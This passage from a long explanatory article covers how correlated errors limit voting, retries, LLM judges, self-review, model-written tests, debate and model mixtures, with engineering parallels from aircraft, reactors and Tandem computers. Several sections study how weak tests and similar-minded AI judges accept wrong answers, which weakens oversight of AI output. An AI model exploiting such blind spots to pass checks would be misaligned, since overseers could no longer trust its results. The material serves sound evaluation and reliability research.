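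The full run contained correlated errors. If all moves were equally hard, the first two samples should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, because the model's reasoning had often become confused and repetitive. The system therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format and drew new ones. This removed some of the repeated errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

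The puzzle suited voting. The prompt included a complete strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Every move had one right answer, and a program could easily tell whether two answers matched. The model's mistakes also seem to have been mostly random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a ten-disk version of the puzzle and found that their failures fitted a gradual accumulation of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

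Voting on every step works only if the model always gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If the model gave the same wrong move 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the three-vote rule would choose the right move only 23% of the time. One such move among the million would probably have ruined the solution. Meyerson and colleagues expect this to be a greater problem when a model has to work out the strategy itself. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that the model does not keep making the same mistake.

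## Retries and reviews when the checker makes errors too

Coverage assumes a checker that always recognizes a right answer, but most real checkers make mistakes. A test suite leaves out some cases, and a model that reviews another model's work may misread the task in the same way. If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, each extra attempt is another chance for it to accept one.

### The accuracy of an accepted answer

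Suppose that an attempt at a task is right with chance s, and that the checker accepts a right answer with chance t and a wrong one with chance f, the false acceptance rate. An attempt can then end in three ways. The checker accepts a right answer with chance st, accepts a wrong answer with chance (1 − s)f, or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the next attempt has the same three chances, so retrying never changes the ratio of the first two. The answer that the checker finally accepts is right with chance

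st / (st + (1 − s)f).

More retries make it more likely that the system returns an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. The next table shows the result for a checker that accepts every right answer (t = 1).

| Solve rate s | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

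The false acceptance rate has to be well below the solve rate, so a checker that is good enough for easy tasks can be useless for hard ones. Rejecting right answers also does harm. If the checker in the first column accepted only half of the right answers, the 69% would fall to 53%.

Like the binomial formula for votes, this formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, and that f is 5%. With unlimited retries, 99% of the accepted answers are right on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones, for an average of 58%. Putting the average solve rate of 45.5% into the formula gives 94% instead.

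### Weaker models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem has a few original tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and counted a solution as right only if it also passed the extended tests. In one problem, the program has to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution also converted them to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because those contained only whole numbers.

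Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those the tests accepted. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and write more fragile programs. But the formula predicts the same pattern even if the tests catch the same share of each model's mistakes, because a model with a lower solve rate submits more wrong solutions for each right one.

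They also describe a simple model of retrying, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the total and have a solve rate of 87%, while the other 42% are hard and have a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every right solution and 25% of wrong ones. The table gives the resulting outcomes.

| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right solution | Accepts a wrong solution | Accepts nothing | Chance that a solution accepted on the last attempt is right |
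|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | |

The last column falls because mostly hard problems remain after the first attempt. From the third attempt on, an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong solution equals the benefit of a right one, stopping after two attempts is best. If the harm is ten times the benefit, not using the model at all is best.

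The measured results were similar. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models tested. For some models, though, wrong acceptances rose much more slowly as attempts increased, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models solve more of these problems, but people also give them harder ones.

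### How many wrong answers real tests accept

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems in real software. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes tests taken mostly from the human developers' fix. *UTBoost* (2025) added more tests and found 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found many more by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

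The false acceptance rate is higher than 20%, because it is a share of the wrong patches, not of the accepted ones. If the new scores are correct, the top agent's patch was wrong on 37.8% of problems, and the original tests accepted a wrong patch on 16.6% of problems. The tests therefore accepted about 44% of its wrong patches. The true figure could be lower, since the new tests may reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on which of the invented patches were wrong, and those models could share mistakes.

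In one case, 25 patches were supposed to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text, but none of them converted other kinds of values to text. All 25 passed the original test because it used only a text password.

Retrying does little good when the tests miss the mistake that models tend to make. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, makes one mistake 30% of the time, and makes other mistakes the other 60%. If the tests catch every mistake except the common one, only a third of wrong answers pass, but three-quarters of the answers that pass are wrong.

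Tests can also miss problems in code unrelated to the task. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traced 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong to faulty extra changes.

Human reviewers reject even more. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches. After an adjustment for the reviewers' strictness, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI patches worked but were badly written, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of how many were wrong. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments.

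Some tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests for one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that also works.

Better tests can lower the false acceptance rate, f. *AutoCode* (2025) describes a way to generate tests for programming contests. These tests accepted less than 2% of wrong solutions, even when the researchers left out part of the method. For a task with a 1% solve rate, an accepted answer would be right 37% of the time if f is 1.7%, compared with 17% if f is 5%.

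### Checkers that never accept a wrong answer

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as a checker with f = 0. The formula then gives 100% for any solve rate above zero, and rejecting some right answers only makes the process take longer.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of producing a proof, and any proof the checker accepts will be valid. If the answers were instead checked by tests that accept 5% of wrong answers, the first accepted answer would be right only 2% of the time. A search for a computer-checked proof can therefore use thousands of attempts even if most fail in the same ways. Correlated failures make the search longer but cannot make it return an invalid proof.

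The proof checker does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If someone translates the problem incorrectly, every accepted proof will establish the wrong statement, much as every version of a program can contain the same mistake when the specification is wrong.

### Judges that make similar mistakes

Where no tests or proof checker exist, developers often use a second language model as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* asks how this works when the two models make similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

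κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models kept their accuracy but were right independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means observed and expected agreement are equal, and 1 means the models always agree.

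For example, the two models imagined earlier, each right on 80% of four-option questions, both give the right answer on 70% of questions and the same wrong answer on 6%. They therefore agree on 76% of questions, compared with 65.3% for independent models, so κ is 0.31. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, κ does not count two different wrong answers as agreement. But it assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, so misleading questions can raise it.

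In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges, either other models or copies of the same ones, then decided whether each free-text answer was right without seeing the correct answer. All nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

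Accuracy could explain much of that correlation, because accurate models resemble good judges and should also score well. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, all still statistically significant.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 51%. If each model was as accurate in free text as on multiple choice, the judge accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

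A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered itself, so it tends to accept any mistake it would also make. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize or favor a similar model. Kim and colleagues found the same bias when they used one model's answers as the key.

Across 130 models' answers to two sets of hard questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. If the trend continues, AI judges will become less useful as checks as people find it harder to spot the models' mistakes.

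The researchers also trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes. As with the judges, this is a correlation. To show that similarity is the cause, the researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it worse, and they know of no good way to do that.

### Reviewing one's own work

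*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as both solvers and reviewers on nine kinds of task. It measured the benefit of a reviewer as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the solver's accuracy without review. Because this measure pools easy and hard tasks, it can overstate what retries achieve, as in the 94% and 58% example. Still, it predicted well which of 144 solver–reviewer pairs gained most from up to ten attempts.

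Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from review by a model from a different family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, though they were better reviewers of other families' work.

Part of the explanation may be that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This earlier checking would leave fewer errors that a second check by the same model can find.

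Review helped most with math and logic. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, so a reviewer that could not have solved the puzzle can still catch a mistake. Checking a factual answer, however, takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

A model may also do badly at reviewing its own work because its errors are hard for other models to spot too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested reviewers on solutions to very hard math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, and missed fewer in its own.

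*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations for questions about medical images. Its statistical analysis controls for each reviewer's leniency and for how readily reviewers accepted each model's errors. With these controls, all six reviewers still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. The cause could be shared gaps in knowledge or a familiar style of answer.

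Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared ways of using two reviews. The reviews covered 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) generated by a model recorded as Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

This doesn't prove that variety was the reason, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. A smaller model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. The experiment also used planted errors, so it did not test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the planted errors.

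### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Coding agents often write a program and then write tests for it. If the model misunderstood the task, the tests may expect the same wrong output that the program produces.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept at most one program per task, the one whose fault was hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation caught 14% of the faults, and tests from the description alone caught 25%. Every model did better without the code, by about 8 to 18 percentage points.

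Tests that the models wrote from both the code and the description caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check the finished tests did not remove the gap.

The tests in both conditions ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average, so the gap probably came from the outputs the tests expected. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it expects the faulty result. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code confirmed the bug, and only 2.98% exposed it.

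Writing the tests first removes the influence of the code, but the model can still misread the description in the same way when writing both the tests and the code. Konstantinou and colleagues did not compare a model's own tests with tests from a different model, so their results do not show how many of the 75% of faults that the tests missed were due to shared misreadings. The tests may have missed many of them only because the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect.

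### Debate between copies

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran debates among five copies on seven benchmarks, using three formats and two, three or five rounds. They compared a vote on the copies' final answers with a vote on their first answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
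|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72% | 62% |
| Vote without debate | 77% | 72% |
| Best kind of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Worst kind of debate | 66% | 57% |

Of the 18 combinations of model, format and length, nine had a higher average than a single answer and none had a higher average than a simple vote. Debate did win on some benchmarks, including professional medicine questions when the model was Qwen. The worst results came from a format in which one copy combined the others' answers.

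Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each copy starts with some degree of belief in every possible answer and increases its belief in an answer whenever it reads that answer from another copy. The right answer's share of belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same from round to round, which makes it a martingale. In their experiments, the copies' average accuracy did stay nearly flat across rounds.

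Debate can still make the final vote less accurate by making the copies' answers more alike. Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If the copies debate until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

The result depends on how the copies respond to one another. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with one by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% on the medical questions and a vote scored 82%. On school math problems, a vote still did better, scoring 94% to debate's 89%.

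The largest improvement came from never letting a copy change a right answer, which raised the Qwen model's average accuracy to 82–84%. But this requires a perfect checker to identify the right answer, and a system with such a checker could just return that answer.

### Errors over a long chain of work

Small differences between reviewers matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent works through 20 steps, gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and fixes every error a reviewer catches. If errors are independent from step to step, the chance of finishing without an error is (1 − e)²⁰, where e is the share of steps still wrong after review.

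| Review of each step | Steps still wrong | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| Catches half of the errors | 5% | 36% |
| Catches half, and a second reviewer catches half of the rest | 2.5% | 60% |
| Catches 90% of the errors | 1% | 82% |

A reviewer might catch only half of the writer's errors because it is prone to the other half itself. If it misses those every time, a second review by the same reviewer leaves the chance of a clean run at 36%. A different reviewer that catches half of the missed errors raises the chance to 60%.

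The figures are slightly lower if the agent has to redo a rejected step and can get it wrong again. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, the retry formula gives 98.9% as the share of accepted steps that are right, so the chance of a run with no errors is 80%. With the reviewer who catches half, the chance is 34%.

Errors may also cluster in certain tasks, for instance because the agent misunderstood the instructions at the start. For the same average error rate per step, more runs would then be error-free, but each run that went wrong would contain more errors on average.

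## Attempts to make failures differ

Redundancy adds little when the components fail in the same cases, as when a second reviewer misses the same errors as the first. Engineers have tried to make failures differ by changing the program, its input or the physical quantity it measures. Users of language models similarly vary prompts, tools and models.

### Different software in aircraft

The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 use different programs for the same flight control functions. According to Bishop, the computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. This diversity was an additional reason for confidence in airliners that depended on software more than any before them, though Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus did not rely on it to get the aircraft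 certified.

Boeing decided against having separate teams write different software for its 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between programmers and system engineers. Boeing considered those conversations an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. For example, if a requirement leaves out a case that occurs only in crosswind landings, a programmer who can talk freely to the engineers may discover the gap. Three isolated teams may all follow the faulty requirement and write programs that agree on the wrong output.

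Both companies did use different processors. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) consider this essential in airliners because manufacturers have to buy complex microprocessors that are notorious for bugs.

A 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues found no reports of a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software. This is weak evidence that diversity works, because such catastrophes should be very rare even with one carefully tested program. Ten million flight hours without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than about three times per ten million hours. The maximum allowed rate for flight control systems is 300 times lower.

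Versions have disagreed in service, and some of those disagreements may have come from software failures that diversity prevented from doing harm. Others may have come from brief hardware faults, which identical copies would also have survived, or may have been false alarms in which both versions were correct. Littlewood and colleagues still think it reasonable to believe that diversity helped. Software quality varies a lot between projects, so a second version is insurance against the first being unusually bad.

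There is little evidence about which differences between versions are most useful. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the benefits of these differences may not be additive. Once two teams face sufficiently different problems, another difference may have no benefit, or may force one team to use tools it knows less well. Prescribing a different algorithm for each team also lengthens the shared specification, which creates more opportunities for a mistake that affects every version.

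Making programs differ early in design seems generally more useful than making them differ later. Two programs with different overall structures will probably also differ in their code, which gives some protection against coding mistakes and compiler errors. Using two programming languages gives little protection against a misunderstood requirement. Ron and colleagues found that using different languages and agent tools did little to prevent shared failures in the interceptor programs written by AI.

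Failures can also differ by luck. Bishop describes two reactor protection programs with faults in similar functions. One fault could only change a correct 0 to a 1, and the other could only change a correct 1 to a 0, so the two faults never caused a failure on the same input.

### Different sensors and physical principles

With *functional diversity*, two systems do the same job using different measurements or physical principles. An aircraft can estimate its speed or altitude with several kinds of instrument. In CANDU nuclear reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Either system can stop the reactor, so they don't need to vote.

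Functional diversity can protect against a wrong requirement, which different code usually cannot. For example, engineers might set a temperature limit too high because they overlooked one kind of leak. Every program that correctly applies the limit will react too late, but a system that monitors pressure may still stop the reactor in time. Bishop warns that relying too much on different code may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". He thinks N-version programming is better suited to railway signaling, where the requirements are well established and functional diversity offers no real alternative.

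Systems that look very different can still share parts, and Littlewood and Strigini advise designers to check for this explicitly. For instance, two reactor systems might read different sensors but process the readings with the same software library, and a fault in that library could disable both.

### One program with slightly different inputs

Data diversity runs a single program on slightly different forms of the same input, in the hope that at least one of them avoids the fault. This is much cheaper than writing several versions. The changes to the input must be small enough that the correct output stays the same or remains acceptable. Many control systems can tolerate such changes because their sensors are already imprecise.

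Paul Ammann and Knight tested this on seven faults in the programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. When a program failed, they moved each radar point a short distance in a random direction and ran the program again. They assumed a checker that recognized every failure. The table shows the share of failures that remained.

| Fault | One retry, points moved by 0.01 | One retry, points moved by 0.1 | Three retries, points moved by 0.1 |
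|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven faults | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fault in program 7 | 59% | 26% | 3% |
| Fault in program 9 | 90% | 39% | 7% |
| One fault in program 6 | 98% | 87% | 75% |

Even the larger movement was small, because the coordinates ranged from −40 to 40 and the original experiment had rounded them to the nearest 0.1. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the chance that a retry would fail again varied by fault from 0 to 99%.

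The result depends mainly on the size and shape of the region of inputs on which the program fails. A small change to an input easily moves it out of a tiny or narrow region, but not out of a large one. If every retry on the fault in program 6 had an 87% chance of failing, 66% of the failures would remain after three retries. In fact, 75% remained, because some inputs were harder to move out of the region than others.

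The kind of change made to the input matters too. Ammann and Knight suggest that if a program needs only the relative positions of points, it could also rotate them all or move the origin. But three points on a line stay on a line when rotated, so a program that mishandles that case will probably fail again. Moving each point separately takes the points off the line.

Neither change corrects a general misunderstanding, such as the circle mistake in the AI-written programs. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the computed radius is 13, but the correct radius is 5. Moving the third point to (5, 1.1) lowers the computed radius only to about 11.9.

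Voting among copies of a program that receive different inputs creates another problem. If the inputs are close to a boundary between two outputs, small differences between them can make correct copies disagree. Different versions can also disagree when there are several right answers. In Bishop's example, a railway system can safely stop either of two trains and let the other pass, but all the versions have to choose the same one.

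### Identical copies in Tandem computers

Inputs can differ between runs without anyone planning it. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) pointed out that faults in software already in use are often transient, so the same program may succeed on a second try. Testing tends to remove the faults that cause a failure every time, and those that remain often cause one only after an unusual combination of events.

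Tandem's computers, which processed transactions for businesses, ran each critical program on two processors. The main copy did the work and regularly sent its state to a backup, which took over if the main processor stopped. Tandem designed this system to handle hardware faults, and both copies contained the same software faults.

In *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (1995), Lee and Iyer studied 200 problem reports from about four months in 1991. They counted 169 failures caused by the operating system's software, leaving out five unclear or unusual cases. In 138 of them, or 82%, only one processor stopped and the rest of the system kept running.

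But the backup repeated the same task without triggering the fault in only 40 of the 138 cases. In one case, the main processor was so busy that it ran out of memory buffers, and a fault made the program continue as if it had received one. Lee and Iyer think the backup succeeded because its processor had a buffer available.

In another 28 cases, the backup did not have to repeat the task. For example, an operator's command might have caused the failure, and the system did not automatically send that command to the backup. In 22 cases, the failure was in a backup process, so the redundancy itself had introduced the fault. Leaving out these 50 cases reduces the survival rate from 82% to 74%. But Tandem's engineers believed that customers left about 80% of software failures unreported and that the system survived most of those. If so, the true rate could be as high as 96%.

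In 17 cases the same fault stopped both processors. Lee and Iyer doubt that a third copy would help much, because a fault that stops two processors may also stop three. Restarting works when the failure depends on timing, memory or the order of events, but not when the input alone causes it, as happened in the two units on Ariane 5.

### Rewording, randomness and unusual methods

Rewording a question is a form of data diversity for language models. Suppose a yes-or-no question has many possible wordings, and a model is right 80% of the time with two-thirds of them and 20% of the time with the rest. If the user picks one wording at random and takes a majority vote over many samples, the result has a one in three chance of being wrong. If each sample uses a new wording, 60% of samples are right on average, so the majority is almost certain to be right.

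Rewording does harm when good wordings are in the minority. With the proportions reversed, only 40% of samples are right and a large vote is almost certain to be wrong, whereas a single wording would have a one in three chance of success. Rewording therefore helps when a model is usually right but misreads one wording. It cannot correct a false belief that the model expresses under nearly every wording. In Ding's study, the largest GPT-4.1 model repeated many of its wrong answers even when different students wrote the prompts.

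Translating the question is a bigger change of the same kind. Translation may help if the model learned different things from texts in different languages, but a bad translation changes the question's meaning.

Users can also make the samples more random by raising a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose an answer is a single token and, at a temperature of 1, the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 10%. At a temperature of 2, the figures are about 47%, 33% and 19%. The ranking stays the same, so a vote over many samples still chooses the first wrong answer.

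A higher temperature is more useful with a good checker. If the right answer has a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, it has about a 9% chance at a temperature of 2, so repeated sampling finds it in far fewer tries.

In long answers, the randomness affects every token, which can change which final answer is most common but also creates more chances for a mistake. If each token in a 500-token answer has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, 61% of answers have no errors. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 0.5%, only 8% have none.

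Another approach is to ask for an unusual solution. Nogueira and colleagues tried this with contest problems, and it made almost no difference to how often programs failed together. A prompt could instead name a different method for each program. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, one program could use a geometric formula and another could search numerically for a suitable center. The second program would not need to compute the circle through the points, which was the common mistake. But Littlewood and Strigini's warning applies here too, because a model may make more mistakes with a less suitable method.

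### Different tools and evidence

Giving AI agents different tools or sources of information resembles functional diversity. If five agents rely on the same faulty document, rewording their instructions won't help. An agent that measures the quantity directly, or consults a source with a different origin, might find the error.

Two experiments described earlier give some support to this idea. Ma and Zhang corrected more wrong votes by having a model write programs than by asking it to answer again. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, models caught more faults when they wrote tests without seeing the faulty code.

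Different tools can also rely on the same source. Two search engines may return copies of one mistaken article, and two calculations may start from the same wrong number.

### Mixing models

In *mixture-of-agents*, several language models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers. Unlike a vote, the aggregator can use parts of several answers or write a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports consistently better results when the answers came from several different models than when they all came from one.

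Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six open models in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* and found the opposite. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4-based judge compares a system's answers with GPT-4's. After an adjustment for length, the judge preferred the combined answers 59.1% of the time when they came from all six models, and 65.7% of the time when all six came from the best model, WizardLM. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, while the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixed group included much weaker answers.

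Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 experiment took its repeated answers from a weaker model, which would explain the different result. AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, so it does not show how often models make the same factual mistake.

They then ran three small models on tests with right answers. Each model was best at one of the tests. An aggregator always combined six answers. The table shows accuracy with the general-purpose model, Qwen2-7B, as the aggregator.

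| Source of the answers | General knowledge | Predicting what code does | Competition math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Two answers from each of three models | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Best of 13 mixed groups for the test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model for the test | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Repeated answers from the best model beat every mixed group, although on general knowledge the margin was only 0.1 points. In math, combining six answers was worse than using one answer from the best model, probably because the aggregator was weaker at math than the model whose answers it combined.

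This comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best for each kind of question. Li and colleagues also considered a mixture of all three tests, in which the same group answered every question. The best mixed group averaged 60.0%, and six answers from the best single model averaged 59.7%. The difference is too small to show much, but it suggests that mixing can make sense when models have different strengths and the user cannot choose between them in advance.

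Another comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B, which were almost equally accurate at general knowledge (66.4% and 66.2%). Combining six answers from Llama gave the right answer 71.3% of the time, and combining six from Qwen did so 69.0% of the time. Combining three from each scored 70.7%, better than the average of the two but worse than Llama alone. It was hard to tell from the models' individual scores which would do better with six answers, so Littlewood and Miller's advice to use both methods when there is no reason to prefer one would have worked reasonably well here.

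Adding a second model can improve accuracy even after repeated sampling from the first. After Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen, adding Llama raised accuracy by about two points. Adding a model that was five points less accurate than Qwen lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

To separate quality from diversity, they examined about 70 groups on each test, varying both the models and the temperature (0.5 to 1.2). They measured quality by the members' average accuracy and diversity by the effective number of distinct answers. Depending on the test, accuracy was 2.6 to 4.7 points higher for each standard deviation of quality and 1.4 to 2.8 points higher for each standard deviation of diversity. The best groups usually had high quality and fairly low diversity. However, the diversity measure counts any difference between answers, including differences unrelated to whether the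 answers are wrong.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting improved reliability more when different models wrote the programs, but they measured the improvement from the members' average reliability. If that average is low, a mixed group may gain more from voting and still be less reliable than the best model.

A hypothetical example shows where the balance lies. Suppose that three strong models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and that all three are wrong together on 8%, with no other overlap. A vote among them is wrong on 8%. Now replace two of them with weaker models whose errors are independent of each other and of the strong model's. If each weaker model is wrong on a share w of questions, the vote is wrong on

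0.2w + 0.8w².

The mixed group is wrong on 4.4% of questions if the weaker models' error rate, w, is 14%, and on 13.2% if w is 30%. It beats the three strong models if w is below about 21.5%, and does worse than one strong model alone if w is above 25%. Real models' errors are rarely independent, so the weaker models would usually need error rates below these thresholds to give the same results.

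Adding a weak model to a group does less harm when a reliable checker tests the answers. With a perfect checker, a wrong answer wastes only time and money, so a weak model is worth adding if it solves tasks that the others cannot.

### Choosing models by their shared failures

The usual way to form a group is to choose the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that this is the best choice if the models make independent errors, so only correlations can justify choosing differently. In the paper's example, a group with an average accuracy of 81% gets a question wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error, while a group from different families, with an average accuracy of 72%, gets it right. This example covers only one question, so it cannot show which group is better overall.

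To choose a group of models, a developer can give every candidate the same tasks with known answers and record each model's wrong answers. The developer then compares possible groups by counting the failures that matter for the intended use. For a majority vote, the developer counts the tasks that more than half of the group gets wrong; for retries with a perfect checker, the tasks that every member gets wrong; and for a cross-check that looks for disagreement, the tasks on which the models give the same wrong answer.

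The number of possible groups grows quickly, with 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* uses a statistical model called a Gaussian copula to estimate how each group will behave. For each question, every language model gets a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and a score below that model's cutoff counts as an error. Each language model's accuracy determines its cutoff, and correlations between the hidden scores make some models tend to fail together. In the paper's numerical tests, the copula reproduced the error behavior of real models well.

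Developers need many test tasks to measure shared failures accurately. If a group truly fails on 5% of tasks, a test with 200 tasks will contain about ten such failures, but anything from four (2%) to 16 (8%) would be unsurprising. Choosing the best of thousands of groups makes the error worse, because the chosen group will often have been lucky on those 200 tasks. Developers should therefore test the chosen group again on new tasks, and repeat the measurement whenever one of the models changes.
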